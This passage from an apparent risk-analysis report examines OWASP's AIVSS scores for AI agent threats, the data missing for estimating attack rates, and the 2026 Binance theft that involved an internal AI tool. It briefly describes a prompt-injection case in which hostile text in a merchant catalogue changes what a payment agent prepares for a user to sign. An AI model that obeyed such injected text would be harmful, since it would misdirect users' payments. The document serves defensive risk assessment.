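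Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5 of AIVSS to score 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. In one of these threats, hostile text in a place such as a merchant's catalogue changes what the agent prepares for the user to sign. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.3, and the agent factors add up to 6.5. Version 0.5 averages the two numbers and multiplies the result by 0.97, the value for a flaw that has a working demonstration but no known use in real attacks:

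(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

That puts the threat in the "high" band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. It is also lower than the CVSS score alone, so taking the agent's powers into account made the flaw look less severe. OWASP has since changed the formula. In version 0.8, the agent factors fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

8.3 + (10 − 8.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 9.4

This calculation keeps the total of 6.5, although the two versions differ in one of the ten factors. The threat is now rated "critical", even though neither the attack nor the agent has changed.

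Neither number measures how likely a compromise is. Under version 0.5, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 in an agent with a factor total of 4.0 gets 6.3, the same as a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 in an agent with a factor total of 9.0. There is no reason to expect attackers to succeed equally often against the two. The formula also leaves out how often the agent runs, so one that runs twice a year can get the same score as one that runs 10,000 times a month.

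Version 0.8 multiplies the score by 0.67 for strong mitigation, which is the largest reduction it gives for defences. A sandbox that stops 80% of attacks and one that stops 99% might both qualify as strong, even though the first lets through 20 times as many. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it when companies report how well their defences work.

Aviv and colleagues found that different people score threats similarly. Eight independent experts rated a sample of the threats, and their answers led to the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. A statistic that corrects for chance agreement was estimated at 0.80, but with a wide 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.98. Agreement between raters isn't evidence of how often the threats lead to compromises, though. To connect the bands to probabilities, someone would have to check whether "high" threats lead to more compromises than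 "medium" ones, and the protocol had no complete public deployment where this could be done.

OWASP warns users not to average scores across findings, because going from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to the arithmetic within each score, because adding half a point for limited memory to half a point for limited tools relies on a judgement, rather than a measurement, that the two are equally dangerous.

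AIVSS is more useful for deciding what to fix. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant. The underlying flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the final AIVSS score is 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since patching the flaw would accomplish little. AIVSS is less helpful so far for ranking threats. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores are all between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are critical. OWASP assumed weak or no defences in all ten, which partly explains this.

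### Missing data

| Missing figure | Who could supply it | What it would help estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions and commands, by type of task | Vendors | Amount of use |
| Blocked attacks and other near misses | Vendors and companies that run agents | How often agents meet attacks |
| Incident reports that include losses | Victims, insurers and government agencies | Loss per compromise |
| Attacks on decoy repositories | Researchers and code-hosting sites | How often agents meet attacks |

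The most basic gap in the data is the total number of sessions. Published collections of agent failures don't count the sessions that went well. Anthropic's harm rates for manual approval and auto mode cover only flagged sessions, so converting them to rates for all sessions would also require knowing what share of sessions its safety systems flagged. Vendors could publish session totals by type of task without revealing anyone's code. Command counts would help too, because an agent has many more chances to encounter hostile text in a session of 400 commands than in a session of ten.

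Incident databases have the same weakness. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallet. The tools missed a flaw in how two components interacted, and attackers stole more than $100 million. A reader can't tell from this how many flaws the same tools caught, or how often human reviewers miss similar ones. The case also involves no attack on an agent, so anyone counting "AI incidents" would need to separate it from attacks on agents.

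Near misses would be the quickest to collect. In the example at the start of this section, 49 attacks fail for every one that succeeds. After two years, a company would have about one data point if it recorded only compromises, and about 50 if it also recorded failed attacks.

If the company can reliably recognise attacks, it learns something even when it finds none. By the rule used earlier for tests with no successes, 10,000 sessions without an attack would show with 95% confidence that the encounter rate is below about 1 in 3,300. Showing that it is below 1 in 50,000 would take 150,000 sessions without an attack, which is 15 months of records from one company of this size, or one month of pooled records from 15 such companies. The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, which is not true if many of them read the same hostile library.

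Researchers could also set up decoy repositories, similar to VulnCheck's deliberately vulnerable servers. Each decoy would look like an active project that uses agents to sort its issues. Its access keys would open nothing but would trigger an alarm if anyone tried them. Counting the hostile issues and pull requests that arrive each month would give a first estimate of how often unattended agents encounter attacks. The count would mainly reflect attackers who try many projects at random, because someone targeting a particular company has no reason to visit a decoy.

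### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's own AI tools to reach its engineers' computers. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) compares this with the previous record cryptocurrency theft, the $1.5 billion that Bybit lost in February 2025.

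The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. In June, an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September, they lured another employee into a fake job interview and got him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

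On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' machines, one of which had permission to deploy containers on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy their own container, and a script in it started the theft. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), they were still taking money almost four hours after the first transfer. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it.

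Binance also says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Estimating risk from those 57 failures alone would have given an average loss near zero. But a success rate of about 5% could also produce 57 failures in a row, and at $6.3 billion per success, the expected loss would be more than $300 million per attack. If the theft counts as a 58th attack, the average loss is about $109 million, though none of the 58 attacks caused a loss close to that amount. The attacks surely differed in quality, so these figures only show how little anyone could have learned about the worst case from the record.

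The same thing can happen to a company with much less to lose. Suppose that in the invented example, with 0.48 compromises a year, 99% of compromises cost $50,000 and 1% cost $20 million. The expected loss is about $120,000 a year, and the rare case accounts for 80% of it. That case happens about once in 200 years, so the company will probably never see one and will estimate from its own records that it loses about $24,000 a year.

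Even the size of Binance's loss depends on how loss is defined. The company says about $2.85 billion of the $6.3 billion has been frozen or intercepted. It had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October, but Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026) points out that this figure measures what customers got back, not what Binance recovered from the thieves.

How much the AI tool contributed is unclear. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the $9 billion is in Australian dollars) notes that Binance didn't say what the tool was or how the attackers used it to take over the laptops. Binance's report refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean that the attackers altered the tool or only that they used it through an employee's account. It isn't publicly known whether the tool was designed to run commands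 on other people's machines, whose permissions it used, whether anyone had to approve its actions, or whether prompt injection played a part. Điện tử Ứng dụng adds that the report doesn't conclude that the AI made the transfers itself, and that no independent assessment is complete.

Without those details, nobody can say which factor in the risk equation the tool changed. If it was designed to manage many employees' computers, its blast radius included every credential on them, and the loss was possible from the day Binance connected the tool. If the attackers first had to exploit a flaw in it, a patch might have stopped them.

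In either case, an average over all of Binance's employees would have been a poor guide to the risk, because only a few engineers had direct access to the wallets. A company can use the equation to estimate everyday losses. For access like those engineers had, it can work out the most that a single compromised agent or account could cost and set a limit on that amount, which doesn't require knowing how often attacks occur.
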